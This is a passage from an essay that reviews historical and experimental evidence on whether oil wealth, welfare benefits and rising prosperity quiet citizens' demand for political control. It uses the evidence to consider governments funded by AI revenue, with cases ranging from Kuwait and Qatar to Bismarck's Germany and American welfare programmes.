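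The size of the effect is also uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if Andersen and Ross place the change in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they place it in 1984. They think both figures are too low because their estimate averages over dictatorships and democracies, and other studies suggest that oil keeps dictatorships in place without harming democracies. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) likewise found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies.

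Studies published after the reply still disagreed. Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, studied up to 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008 and found no robust long-run effect, including after 1980. But their method requires a democracy score that changes at some point, so the test that used the same score as the earlier studies left out Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Libya. Rentier theory predicts that oil-rich monarchies will stay unchanged while dictatorships elsewhere give way, so the test excluded some of the cases that best support the theory. Lall used statistical estimates to fill gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data, and the results then supported Andersen and Ross.

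A 2014 review by Anar Ahmadov, also cited by Blanco and her co-authors, combined 29 studies and found that oil had a small negative effect on democracy overall. The effect was somewhat stronger in the Middle East and North Africa, but in Latin America oil was associated with more democracy. Oil has probably helped some dictatorships survive since the 1970s. But since the direction of the effect varies by region, it probably depends a great deal on what governments do with the money and what their citizens already expect of them.

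### Does being taxed make people demanding?

Countries differ in too many ways for these comparisons to show why people in oil states are quiet. Experiments can isolate the effect of taxation, one possible explanation.

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A random draw determined which of 356 neighbourhoods the tax collectors covered. Most residents had never dealt with a formal tax. In the neighbourhoods the campaign covered, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent in the others.

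Surveys are an unreliable measure of political engagement, and Congo had postponed its elections indefinitely. So Weigel and the provincial government created new ways to take part, including town hall meetings where residents could question officials about taxes and spending, as Weigel explained on a World Bank blog. The campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, which implies an increase from roughly 16 to 21 percent. Taking part cost the average resident about a day's household income, so these people were willing to act on their wish for a say.

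It is less clear why they did. Weigel found that residents of the taxed neighbourhoods came to believe that the government had more revenue, lost less of it to leakage and had a greater duty to provide public goods. They may have resented losing money, or concluded that this government was now worth lobbying. In the voting formula, the second reaction raises B, the value of what a person could win, and perhaps p, the chance of winning it. The distinction matters for rich rentier states. If the tax worked by showing people that their government had money, citizens of Kuwait could have the same motive without being taxed, because they already know that their government has money.

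*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) directly compared taxes with windfalls, using experiments within a public awareness campaign for 1,863 citizens in Indonesia. The Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?* summarises the work and reports that citizens were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes. FORRT, which keeps a register of replications, lists a check that reproduced seven of eight claims using Paler's own data and code. That is reassuring about the calculations, but it can't show whether people elsewhere would react the same way.

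Experiments by Brandon de la Cuesta and co-authors in Ghana and Uganda give some reason to doubt that oil money buys political quiet. People were about as willing to demand accountability over oil and aid money as over taxes. One possible reason is that people can regard the country's oil as theirs without having paid anything for it.

All these experiments took place in countries where many people are poor, and paying a tax makes a household slightly poorer, so they are evidence about taxation, not comfort. They also tested what happens when people start paying tax or think about paying it. People who stop paying after a lifetime of taxes might keep the habit of asking where the money goes.

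### From oil money to AI money

A government that lived on AI profits would resemble a rentier state in one important respect, since most citizens would have no part in earning its revenue. The comparison is loose, though, because Beblawi's rents come from foreigners, whereas a country with large AI companies would probably collect much of its money from sales at home. Whether citizens would feel taxed depends on how the government collects that money. The token tax that *Position* proposes is a surcharge on AI services sold to final users. If companies passed it on, the family in the flat would pay a little tax whenever the children used their AI tutor, though with money that came from the government. Tax collectors in Kananga prompted residents to attend town hall meetings, but a slightly higher price would be unlikely to have that effect on the parents.

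Another difference is that most of the evidence on oil concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, while the debate about AI is largely about people who already vote, pay taxes and belong to independent organisations. Even democracies with oil are an unreliable guide. In Norway, for example, most adults still work and pay taxes, so the government depends on them in ways that full automation would end. Morrison's results on oil are therefore not a good reason to expect AI revenue to make democracies more stable.

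The most serious problem for the pacification claim is that few oil states provide material abundance. In Ross's figures, fuel exports equaled 46.1 percent of GDP in Kuwait and 45.4 percent in Nigeria, so the oil term lowers both countries' democracy scores by about 1.6 points. But Kuwaiti citizens were well provided for while most Nigerians were poor, so material comfort is not a plausible explanation for political quiet in Nigeria. Andersen and Ross use a better measure, oil income per person, but their lower threshold of $100 a year, or 27 cents a day, is too low to indicate abundance.

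Few states combine large oil revenues with a high standard of living for nearly all their citizens. The main ones are Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Brunei. Averages across all oil states therefore mostly describe places where comfort can't have caused political quiet.

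## What have citizens of the rich Gulf monarchies done?

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies are among the people best provided for by rulers they did not choose. Some have still challenged those rulers. Kuwaitis elected combative parliaments for decades, and many Bahrainis rose up in 2011. Most Qataris, however, voted in 2024 to give up their only national elections. All three governments have arrested or punished critics, so a lack of protest there does not prove that people are content.

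### Who demonstrated in Bahrain

Bahrain has much less oil revenue per person than its neighbours, but it offers unusually direct evidence on how comfort relates to protest. Its royal family is Sunni, and most of its citizens are Shia. In early 2009, the political scientist Justin Gengler surveyed a nationally representative sample of 435 households in the first mass political survey of ordinary Bahrainis. He described the results three years later in an article for MERIP, which publishes research on Middle Eastern politics.

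Survey respondents reported whether they had joined a demonstration in the previous three years. Gengler then estimated how likely Sunnis and Shia were to have done so, holding their other characteristics equal. The estimated likelihood was 7 percent for Sunnis who called their household's economic situation "very good", 16 percent for "good", 29 percent for "poor" and 45 percent for "very poor". Among Shia, it was 48 percent for the best-off and 51 percent for the worst-off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best-off Shia were at least as likely to have demonstrated as the worst-off Sunnis.

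Gengler argues that Shia objected to a system that limited their social standing and access to power because of their sect. In the survey, 13 percent of Sunni households had a member in the police or armed forces, but none of the 127 employed Shia men who gave their occupation worked in either. A higher income would not have changed this. Ordinary Sunnis also had little power, but the state treated them as its supporters, and they expected jobs and benefits in return. Comfort seems to have quieted people who had a recognised place in the system, but not those the system excluded.

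The Sunni figures could partly reflect reverse causation, since a loyal Sunni might get a good government job and a demonstrator might lose one. They also measure action rather than the wish for control. Poor Sunnis may have marched for housing or wages, and comfortable ones may have wanted a say but not enough to demonstrate. Gengler ran six statistical models of political participation, and a household's economic situation mattered in only two, again only among Sunnis.

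The comfortable Sunnis did not stay quiet. When mostly Shia crowds demanded reform in February 2011, large numbers of Sunnis rallied to defend the government. Within a year, thousands were attending the Friday rallies of a new Sunni youth movement that wanted a larger share of state benefits and more influence over decisions. Gengler thinks the government caused this by warning of Shia and Iranian plots. In his account, the warnings roused people "previously content to leave decision-making to the ruling elite", who then decided that the rulers were too soft on the opposition and took Sunni loyalty for granted. If he is right, these people really had been content, but only while they trusted the rulers to look after their interests.

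Fear also kept Sunnis and Shia apart. Ibrahim Sharif, a Sunni who led a secular opposition party, urged other Sunnis to join the protests. A military tribunal tried him with 20 Shia leaders and sentenced him to five years in prison.

### Safety as a substitute for prosperity

Gengler (2016), in *The Political Economy of Sectarianism in the Gulf*, used surveys from Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar to study how worries about disorder affect the link between comfort and obedience. Respondents chose the two national goals they considered most important from a list that included economic development, security and stability, and giving people more say over important state decisions. Those in Kuwait, Oman and Qatar also said whether citizens should always support the state's decisions, even when they disagree with them. The Bahraini survey lacked this question, so Gengler used trust in government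 institutions instead.

The table compares people who were more satisfied than average with their household's finances to people who were less satisfied. It shows how much more likely the more satisfied group was to defer to the state.

| Country | People who put stability first | People who did not choose stability |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | No clear effect | 49% |
| Kuwait | 24% | 80% |
| Oman | No clear effect | No clear effect |
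| Qatar | No clear effect | 55% |

The right-hand column supports the pacification claim in every country except Oman. But people who cared most about stability tended to remain just as deferential when their economic situation was worse. Among the Qataris least satisfied with their finances, those who put stability first had a 64 percent chance of strongly agreeing that citizens should always support the state, compared with 18 percent for those who did not. Gengler concludes that Gulf rulers can win support more cheaply by protecting people from threats than by paying them, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the threats.

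This question is better at measuring whether people would act on a disagreement than whether they want a say. People may dislike a decision and still think citizens should support it. They may also hesitate to give an interviewer the less loyal answer in a country where criticising the government is risky.

Citizens' responses to the benefit cuts of 2015 and 2016 fit less well with the idea that comfort pacifies people. Bahrain's government raised fuel prices by 60 percent with nine hours' notice, and citizens mostly limited their protest to social media. Kuwaitis were richer and the cuts hurt them less, but their parliament fought the government's plans, and oil workers went on strike for three days in April 2016. Gengler attributes the Bahrainis' restraint to the repression after 2011. Shia had learned that activism was dangerous and useless, and Sunnis feared that any criticism would look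 like treason.

### Qatar votes to stop voting

Qatar's 2003 constitution promised that citizens would elect 30 of the 45 members of the Shura Council, which drafts laws and advises the emir. The government repeatedly postponed the election before holding it in October 2021. It let only "original" citizens vote, meaning those from families that had settled in Qatar before 1930. The rule excluded naturalised citizens, including many members of the Al Murrah, a tribe with historical ties to Saudi Arabia.

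Excluded members of the tribe protested, and the authorities arrested several people. International IDEA's *Stability or Elections* describes the protest as considerable, while *Qatar's ruler says his nation will vote on abandoning legislative elections*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, calls the protests minor. Citizens of one of the world's richest countries risked arrest over the right to vote for a council with no influence on defence, security or the economy. Like Bahrain's Shia, they objected to having lower status than other citizens. But naturalised Qataris also have worse access to jobs, benefits and public services, so they may have had material complaints too.

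In October 2024, Emir Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani proposed ending the elections. He said that candidates had competed within families and tribes, and that the contest had taken on "an identity-based character that we are not equipped to handle". He had some reason to worry. A study of Qatar's 2015 municipal elections, co-written by Gengler, found that the best predictor of whether people voted was how many candidates from their own family or tribe were running in their district. The emir's amendments also allowed naturalised citizens to become ministers and council members, which officials presented as a step towards equal citizenship. The government could have extended the vote to naturalised citizens, as International IDEA points out, but instead it took the vote away from the citizens who had it.

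Critics also say the change was illegal. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' statement *Unconstitutional referendum revokes citizens’ right to political participation* (2024) cites Article 146 of the constitution, which permits amendments to citizens' rights and liberties only if they expand them.

The referendum took place on 5 November, three weeks after the emir's speech. Turnout was 84 percent, and 90.6 percent of valid votes were in favour. Ignoring any spoiled ballots, about 76 percent of eligible voters supported the changes, 8 percent opposed them and 16 percent did not vote.

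The result is weak evidence that comfortable people will give up a say in government, because the vote was not free. The emir had told citizens what he wanted, the interior minister ran the referendum committee, and all 45 council members had already approved the plan. Opponents had three weeks to make their case in a country without political parties. Citizens also had to accept or reject 19 amendments as a single package. Naturalised citizens who had no vote in 2021 could support it without losing anything, and the ballot did not offer the option of elections open to all citizens.

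Voters also gave up little influence. The emir said in the same speech that the council "is not a representative parliament in a democratic system" and that its powers would be the same with or without elections. The benefit of electing its members, B in the voting formula, was small.

Contentment probably explains more of the quiet in Qatar than in Bahrain or Kuwait. Qataris were the most deferential people in Gengler's surveys, and International IDEA attributes the referendum result to trust in the country's leaders and a desire for stability in a dangerous region. A sense of futility could also explain the quiet, since the council could do little, and the arrests in 2021 gave opponents a reason for caution. Kristin Smith Diwan, a researcher at the Arab Gulf States Institute, told the Associated Press that the region had seen a popular push for more representation but that the moment seemed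 to have passed. Some Qataris may therefore have wanted a say and then stopped wanting it, but the referendum doesn't show how many.

### Kuwait's combative parliament

Of the rich Gulf monarchies, Kuwait least fits the claim that abundance quiets people's demand for control. Since the 1960s, Kuwaitis have used an elected parliament to question ministers, block laws and influence the choice of crown prince. Rentier theory predicts that they would demand little, because about 80 percent of Kuwaitis with jobs work in the public sector, so most households depend on the government for their income. In *Will Kuwait's Parliamentary Democracy Be Restored, Reformed, or Repudiated?*, Al Jasser and Brown (2025) describe decades of confrontation between parliament and the cabinets that emirs appointed. In 2011, a protest movement demanded that the prime minister resign, and the emir accepted his resignation.

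Kuwaitis used this influence partly to protect their comfort. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Debt, Decree, and Development* (2025) notes that parliament blocked cuts to public-sector wages and subsidies. People who receive a lot from the state have a lot to defend, and Duvenaud expects the same of people living on a basic income. But members of parliament did more than bargain over money. They also exposed corruption and argued over who should be a citizen.

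Two earlier emirs of Kuwait suspended parliament, from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1991. Neither met immediate resistance, but after the second suspension dismissed members eventually led a protest movement, which was still growing when Iraq invaded in 1990. The ruling family promised in exile to restore the constitution, and the United States pressed it to do so. Because Kuwaitis took some time to organise, a year or two without protest is weak evidence that they have accepted losing their parliament.

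On 10 May 2024, Kuwait's emir, Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved a parliament that voters had elected the month before and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. No street protests followed. Turnout in that election had been 62 percent, so people had not lost interest in voting.

A survey from just before the suspension helps explain their reaction. Arab Barometer's *Kuwait’s Suspended Parliament* reports on face-to-face interviews with 1,210 Kuwaitis in February and March 2024. Two thirds agreed that parliament slowed the government down, and 60 percent thought the government could act effectively if parliament did not hold it back. But two thirds also said parliament provided important oversight. Of those who answered a question about democracy, 85 percent said it had problems but was better than other systems. About 80 percent said being able to choose leaders in elections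 was very essential to democracy or, in another version of the question, to human dignity.

These people wanted a say in government but thought their parliament was a poor way to get it. BTI Blog's *Turbulence or Transformation* reads the lack of protest as consent to suspending parliament after years of deadlock, but not as a wish to abandon democracy. The emir had also promised that a committee would propose constitutional reforms within six months, which reassured many citizens. People expected to get their parliament back, perhaps in better shape, so their quiet was different from contentment without control.

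By March 2025, the emir had not kept the promise, and Al Jasser and Brown judged from private conversations that Kuwaitis were increasingly turning against the suspension. Few acted on their opposition in public. Some former members of parliament had begun publishing criticism and visiting diwaniyas, the social gatherings where Kuwaitis discuss politics, but had not agreed on a common plan.

### Losing citizenship

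By then, Kuwaitis had a strong reason to be careful. The government had begun revoking people's citizenship in March 2024 and opened a hotline for reporting anyone who might have forged their papers or held a second nationality. The campaign grew quickly from October. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* found that most of those affected had obtained their nationality legally. They included 31,703 women who had become citizens by marrying Kuwaiti men and who lost their citizenship over a period of about two months.

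The best cumulative total is 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, or 4.6 percent of the official citizen population. It comes from the Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that counts decrees in Kuwait's official gazette. The interior minister put the number at nearly 50,000 in August 2025, and the government has since stopped publishing totals. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic estimated that 250,000 to 300,000 people could be affected, counting wives, children and grandchildren, but that number is much less certain.

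Kuwait continued to revoke citizenships through the rest of the year. The National reported more than 2,000 revocations in June (*Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026) and 415 in October, including a billionaire's (*Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026). Arab Times reported another 33 on 6 December (*Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026). These three batches alone bring the total above 73,000.

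People who lose their citizenship can lose almost everything the state provides. GCHR's *Kuwait* (2026) lists effects on jobs, health care, housing, schooling and travel. One mother told New Lines Magazine that she had lived on a state allowance for widows and housewives, and that without it she might not be able to pay her rent. The new nationality law, Decree-Law 52 of 2026, prevents people from challenging revocations in court, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

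The government has tied the return of benefits to good conduct. The interior minister said on television that women who had lost their citizenship would get their privileges back only "if their security file is clean". Most of the women New Lines Magazine approached agreed to an interview, then withdrew or asked the reporters to delete what they had said. Relatives can be at risk too. GCHR's *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026) reports that the exiled dissident Fawaz Al-Kathiri lost his citizenship and that the authorities took it from his father and brothers a year later.

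Fear therefore best explains Kuwait's silence since late 2024. It explains less of the silence in May 2024, when few people had lost their citizenship. Even then, Kuwaitis had some reason to be afraid, because the authorities had jailed a leading opponent in 2013 and revoked the citizenship of others in 2014. A former member of parliament told New Lines Magazine that Kuwaitis had demonstrated even under Iraqi occupation, but that now nobody dared to mention what was happening. Other Kuwaitis said that people had lost faith in the opposition's leaders, a reason closer to futility than to fear.

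The magazine also found a man whose wants seem to have adjusted to his situation. He is one of the Bidoon, long-term residents whom Kuwait has never recognised as citizens. He said he had learned to cope with the injustice and was better off than people who had just lost their nationality. He had never had the comfort that citizens enjoy, so his resignation must have come from something other than material comfort.

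Comfort still matters in Kuwait, because it gives citizens so much to lose, as the monthly payment would for the family in the flat.

In August 2026, the emir barred naturalised citizens from voting, which they could previously do after 30 years. Semafor's *Kuwait continues to tighten citizenship rules* (2026) noted that the ban had little immediate effect because there was still no parliament to elect. The government has also ended elections to the Municipal Council, where voters used to choose 10 of the 16 members, according to GCHR. The four-year limit on the suspension of parliament expires in May 2028. If the emir keeps to it, turnout in the next election among Kuwaitis who can still vote will be some evidence of whether they still wanted a say during the suspension.

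## Do welfare benefits make citizens quieter or more active?

For decades, Kuwaitis used their parliament to protect their benefits, but they went silent once the government could take those benefits away. Governments without oil have also used benefits to win people over. The best-known attempt began in Germany in the 1880s under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who was open about this aim.

### Bismarck's insurance

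Bismarck faced a growing socialist party, later called the Social Democrats. It demanded both practical reforms, such as a ten-hour working day, and the abolition of private property. In 1878, his government banned most activities of the party and the trade unions, though socialists could still stand for parliament as individuals. The government then introduced insurance for workers against illness (1883), accidents (1884) and old age (1889). Bismarck hoped to create "a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed" (quoted in Kersting 2025, *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*).

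The socialists' vote grew instead, as the totals in German History in Documents and Images' *Election Results in Overview* show.

| Election | Socialist share of the vote | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 9.1% | Before the ban |
| 1881 | 6.1% | Ban in force, no state insurance |
| 1884 | 9.7% | Health insurance law passed, payments not yet begun |
| 1887 | 10.1% | Health insurance paying out |
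| 1890 | 19.7% | Pension law passed the year before |
| 1912 | 34.8% | Ban long expired, all three schemes running |

These totals can't show the effect of the insurance, because the party was also recovering from the ban and its main supporters, industrial workers, were becoming more numerous. About 35 percent of blue-collar workers in Prussia, the largest German state, already had health insurance through a firm, a trade or a miners' guild, so the reform changed little for them. Kersting therefore compared constituencies where the reform covered many new people with constituencies where it covered few, adjusting for the number of workers in each. The data cover 229 constituencies and seven elections from 1874 to 1890.

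Before the reform, the socialist vote followed similar trends in both kinds of constituency. In 1884, each extra percentage point of the population that was newly insured added about 0.745 points to the socialists' vote share. New coverage typically varied between constituencies by 2.15 points (one standard deviation), which corresponds to 1.6 points of extra vote share. The party's average gain in that election was 2.05 points.

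The insurance started in December 1884, after the election, so these voters were not reacting to sick pay. If sick pay had later won them over, the socialists' advantage in these places should have shrunk in 1887 and 1890. But a similar calculation averaging all three elections gives a slightly larger effect, 0.81.

Kersting's explanation is that workers credited the socialists with the reform. Bismarck had admitted in parliament that even this modest reform would not exist without fear of social democracy, and the socialists quoted him in their campaigns. In the voting formula, this gave workers reason to think that p, their chance of changing something, was higher than it looked. The association seems to have lasted. Kersting cites a 2025 study by Bauernschuster and co-authors, which found that parties linked to health insurance gained support in Germany after the Spanish flu.

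The reform may still have changed what socialists wanted. Their members of parliament became more open to compromise, and 19 of the 24 were willing to support a government subsidy for steamship lines because it would help unemployed shipyard workers. The party also promoted sickness funds that workers ran themselves. Roughly 800,000 people joined one in 1885, almost a fifth of all insured workers, even though employers contributed nothing and members had to pay more. Running the funds gave workers practice in self-government, which Tocqueville would have approved of. The opposition Bismarck faced seems to have become less revolutionary but larger.

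Kersting's comparison can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere. The sick pay was also barely enough to live on, so the German case is better evidence of how poor workers respond to a concession than of how comfortable people behave.

### Relief and riots

The American social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward developed a general theory of welfare as pacification in their 1971 book *Regulating the Poor*. They argue in *Poor Relief and the Dramaturgy of Work* that governments expand relief when an economic crisis threatens unrest. When order returns, governments cut relief or make it humiliating to claim, so that people will accept badly paid work.

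Their main evidence comes from the United States. The federal government began paying relief on a large scale in the 1930s, when unemployed people were marching and occupying relief offices, and ended direct relief in the middle of the decade. The next great expansion came in the 1960s. The number of families on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor mothers, rose by 107 percent between December 1960 and February 1969, after rising by only 17 percent in the 1950s. Most of the increase came after 1964, when riots were breaking out in American cities. Many families had been poor enough to qualify in the 1950s too, so need alone does not explain the timing well.

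Critics reply that new laws and court rulings in the 1960s also made more people eligible, and that campaigners told them what they could claim. Social spending also rose strongly in the two decades after the riots, although American cities were much calmer and the theory predicts cuts in calm periods. But much of that growth went to older people, while inflation eroded AFDC payments. The theory therefore explains relief for the poor better than it explains the welfare state as a whole.

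Evidence from other countries supports only half of this argument. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, measured the threat of revolution that governments faced after 1917, partly by whether their country had representatives at the 1919 meeting of the Communist International. Governments under greater threat expanded social policy more in response, but some of the differences between countries lasted for decades, so rulers did not always withdraw the benefits once the threat passed.

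Piven and Cloward also assume that relief restores order. Riots usually die down anyway, so calm after an increase in benefits is weak evidence that the money calmed anyone. Their explanation for the cuts depends on employers needing cheap labour. If AI did all the work, governments would lose that reason for cutting benefits, though they might find others.

### Relying on results

A government that depends on benefits for its support has what the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called output legitimacy, meaning that people accept it because it delivers good results. With input legitimacy, people accept a government because they had a say in its decisions. For example, someone who hates a new tax may pay it without much protest because her side lost a fair election. A government that has only output legitimacy can't tell people they had a say when things go wrong.

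The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973) that the legitimacy of governments in rich capitalist countries depended heavily on what they provided. Citizens took little part in politics and concentrated on careers, leisure and consumption, and in return they expected the state to supply money, free time and security. Habermas called this civic privatism. The arrangement made governments answerable for whatever they promised, so people who might once have regarded unemployment as bad luck would now blame the state.

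The sociologist Claus Offe described the welfare state as a peace formula. Workers received benefits and their unions gained a recognised role, and in exchange they largely stopped challenging capitalism itself. Offe thought benefits could become a burden on the economy, but that abolishing them would bring back the conflict.

Western welfare states survived the cuts of the 1980s without the breakdown one might expect from these arguments, perhaps because angry voters could replace the government without changing the system. People in communist Europe couldn't do that, so communist Europe is a harder test of what happens when a state fails to deliver.

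In *The Soviet Social Contract and Why It Failed* (1993), the political scientist Linda Cook examined the idea that Soviet workers stayed quiet in exchange for secure jobs, stable prices, free services and fairly equal wages. Because nobody can observe an unwritten bargain directly, she asked whether Soviet leaders acted as though they had made one, by protecting jobs and prices even when this harmed the economy. Under Leonid Brezhnev (1964–1982), they largely did.

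In June 1962, the Soviet government raised the price of meat by about 30 percent, and workers in Novocherkassk went on strike. Soldiers shot and killed more than 20 people. The state then kept the official prices of basic foods almost unchanged for most of the next three decades. When Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms began to weaken the state's old welfare guarantees, hundreds of thousands of miners went on strike in July 1989. Their early demands included soap and better food supplies, but by 1991 striking miners wanted Gorbachev to resign. Gorbachev had also made protest much safer, so the weakened guarantees only partly explain the strikes.

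Poland's government broke the bargain three times. In December 1970, it raised food prices shortly before Christmas. Workers on the Baltic coast went on strike, soldiers and police killed more than 40 people, and the party replaced its leader. The new leadership withdrew the increases after more strikes. In June 1976, the government announced even steeper increases, then withdrew them within about a day. In July 1980, it raised meat prices again, and the resulting strikes led to Solidarity, a trade union that was independent of the party and soon had around 10 million members.

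Strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard drew up 21 demands in August 1980. Several were about wages, meat and pensions, but the first was for free trade unions. The government had repeatedly failed to deliver what it promised, and people now wanted a way to hold it to its promises. They had stayed quiet earlier because the government kept delivering and because they feared the police. Poland was also far from material abundance, so we can't tell whether people would have made the same demand of a government that always delivered.

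Benefits can nevertheless help a dictatorship survive. Knutsen and Rasmussen (2017), in *The Autocratic Welfare State*, used data on 140 countries going back to the 1880s and found that old-age pension programmes made autocracies less likely to break down. Autocracies were no less likely than democracies to have such programmes, but covered a smaller share of their people. Knutsen and Rasmussen argue that rulers direct pensions to the groups whose support they need, and that a formal programme makes the promise of future payments believable.

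An officer who expects a pension from the present regime has a good reason to defend that regime. The officer would not have this reason if everyone received the same pension and any new government would keep paying it. This process is therefore different from comfort quieting a whole population.

### Benefits that people defend

In democracies, people sometimes become more active because they receive a benefit. Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* reports that older Americans were once the least politically active age group. Social Security, the public pension system, began in 1935. By the 1970s, it covered nearly all older people and kept almost all recipients out of poverty. By the early 1980s, older Americans were voting, donating to campaigns and contacting officials more than younger people. In 1981, the Reagan administration tried to cut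 benefits for early retirees and delay increases for inflation. Pensioners sent Congress a surge of letters, and such proposals soon disappeared.

Pensioners' health and education also changed over those decades, so the history alone doesn't prove that Social Security made them active. Comparing pensioners with each other is more informative. Richer Americans, including older ones, generally take more part in politics, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found a different pattern when the subject was Social Security. Among 235 people aged 65 or over in a 1990 survey, poorer pensioners were more likely to have contacted an official in the past five years to complain about their payments. They were also more likely than the richest to have voted or donated with Social Security in mind, though both were most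 common at middle incomes.

The result about complaints is based on the few people who complained. In Campbell's model, the chance of complaining is no more than about 6 percent at any income. The estimated effect of income is not statistically significant on its own. It is significant only in combination with a second term that lets the effect vary as income rises.

The likely explanation is that poorer pensioners had more to lose. In 1992, the poorest two fifths of older people received over 80 percent of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth received 18 percent. In the voting formula, a public benefit can raise B, the value of what a person stands to win or lose through politics. This makes Duvenaud's prediction of full-time activists more plausible. But the pensioners were defending their money, so we can't tell from their letters whether people with a secure income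 would fight for a say over schools or courts.

The GI Bill of 1944 seems to have had wider effects. It paid for American veterans of the Second World War to go to college or learn a trade, and 51 percent of them, or 7.8 million people, used it. Mettler (2002), in *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement*, used a 1998 postal survey and interviews, and found that veterans who had used the benefit were more active in civic organisations and politics than those who had not. They reported belonging to 50 percent more civic associations, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *How the GI Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy*. One recipient set up children's baseball teams across central New York, and another joined the civil rights movement. Mettler thinks education made veterans more able to take part, and that being able to count on a generous public programme made them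 more inclined to.

*No Soldier Left Behind*, in the Claremont Review of Books, objects that Mettler misreads the comparison because everyone who received the benefit was also a veteran. Military service could well make people more active, but it can't by itself explain the difference between veterans who used the benefit and veterans who didn't.

A more serious concern is that ambitious, sociable men may have been more likely to enrol in the first place. Nearly two thirds of the veterans had died by 1998, and the survivors had to recall events from decades earlier. Because the GI Bill prepared people for work, its effects may not apply to a payment for people no employer needs.

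### What people learn from claiming

Other benefits appear to make people quieter. Soss (1999), in *Lessons of Welfare*, argues that people judge government as a whole by how a benefits agency treats them. He interviewed about 50 recipients of two American programmes, AFDC and Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), which covers workers who have paid into it.

AFDC recipients had to attend regular reviews, where a caseworker could ask about their private lives and reduce their payments. They tended to conclude that complaining was useless and might make the caseworker punish them. SSDI recipients mostly dealt with the agency when they wanted something from it, and it usually responded. They were more likely to think that speaking up worked. Both groups applied these conclusions to government in general. In the voting formula, AFDC lowered p, the chance that acting would help, and raised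 C, the burden of acting.

SSDI recipients had longer work histories than AFDC recipients, and the public thought better of them, so the programmes were not the only difference between the groups. But Soss could also compare mothers within AFDC. Those with children in Head Start, a preschool programme that involves parents in decisions, had more confidence than the others that they could influence government.

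Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009), in *From Policy to Polity*, tested the idea on a larger group of poor parents, using data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study. The closely supervised cash benefit that replaced AFDC in 1996 was associated with less civic and political activity, while Head Start was associated with more. Both programmes serve mainly poor families, so a benefit reserved for poor people doesn't necessarily make them withdraw from politics. How much power officials have over them seems to matter more.

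In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Receiving Aid, Receiving Respect*, Piven commented on the study. She said that under paternalistic rules "you can only feel angry, you can't feel proud", but that people also draw on other parts of their lives and "are not just putty shaped by institutions."

Evidence on political activity and trust goes against some American reformers' expectation that supervision would produce better citizens. Soss's *Making clients and citizens* describes the "new paternalism", a movement that wanted welfare programmes to direct poor people's behaviour and enforce their civic obligations. In the research on trust that Barnes, Michener and Rains (2023) review, most studies describe low-income people's encounters with benefits staff as negative, and bad experiences reduce their confidence in public institutions. The Institute for Responsive Government's *Democracy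 that Delivers*, which draws on interviews with 260 recipients and 31 staff of American health and food programmes, recommends that agencies regularly involve the people they serve.

Overall, people seem to become more active when they hold a benefit by right and quieter when an official can easily take it away. Kuwait fits this pattern both before and after the mass loss of citizenship there.

People also have to notice that the benefit comes from government. In a 2008 survey, Mettler found that 60 percent of Americans who had claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social programme. They would have had little reason to organise to defend something they did not recognise as a benefit.

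If every adult received an automatic payment, the family in the flat wouldn't have to deal with a caseworker like the ones AFDC recipients feared. But the parents might also miss the experience of asking an agency for something and getting an answer, which encouraged SSDI recipients. And if the AI system could reduce the payment because of how the parents behaved, they would be in much the same position as the mothers on AFDC, except that the system would monitor them constantly.

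## Do populations demand more say as they grow richer?

Over the past two centuries, whole populations have become far richer, mostly through economic growth rather than welfare benefits. If comfort quiets people's demand for control, growth should have quieted it too. Modernisation theory predicts the opposite. In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that the richer a nation is, the better its chances of sustaining democracy.

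### Do dictatorships fall as countries get richer?

Lipset's claim could hold for two reasons. Growth might lead people in dictatorships to demand a say and get it. Or dictatorships might fall from causes unrelated to growth, such as a lost war or a dictator's death, and the democracies that replace them might last only in rich countries. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tried to distinguish these explanations with data on 135 countries from 1950 to 1990, leaving out six that got at least half their income from oil. The table combines some of their income bands and shows how often regimes changed in an average year.

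| Income per head (1985 dollars) | Dictatorships that became democracies | Democracies that became dictatorships |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| $4,001–6,000 | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Over $6,000 | 4.8% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column is striking. No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina in 1975, where income per head was $6,055.

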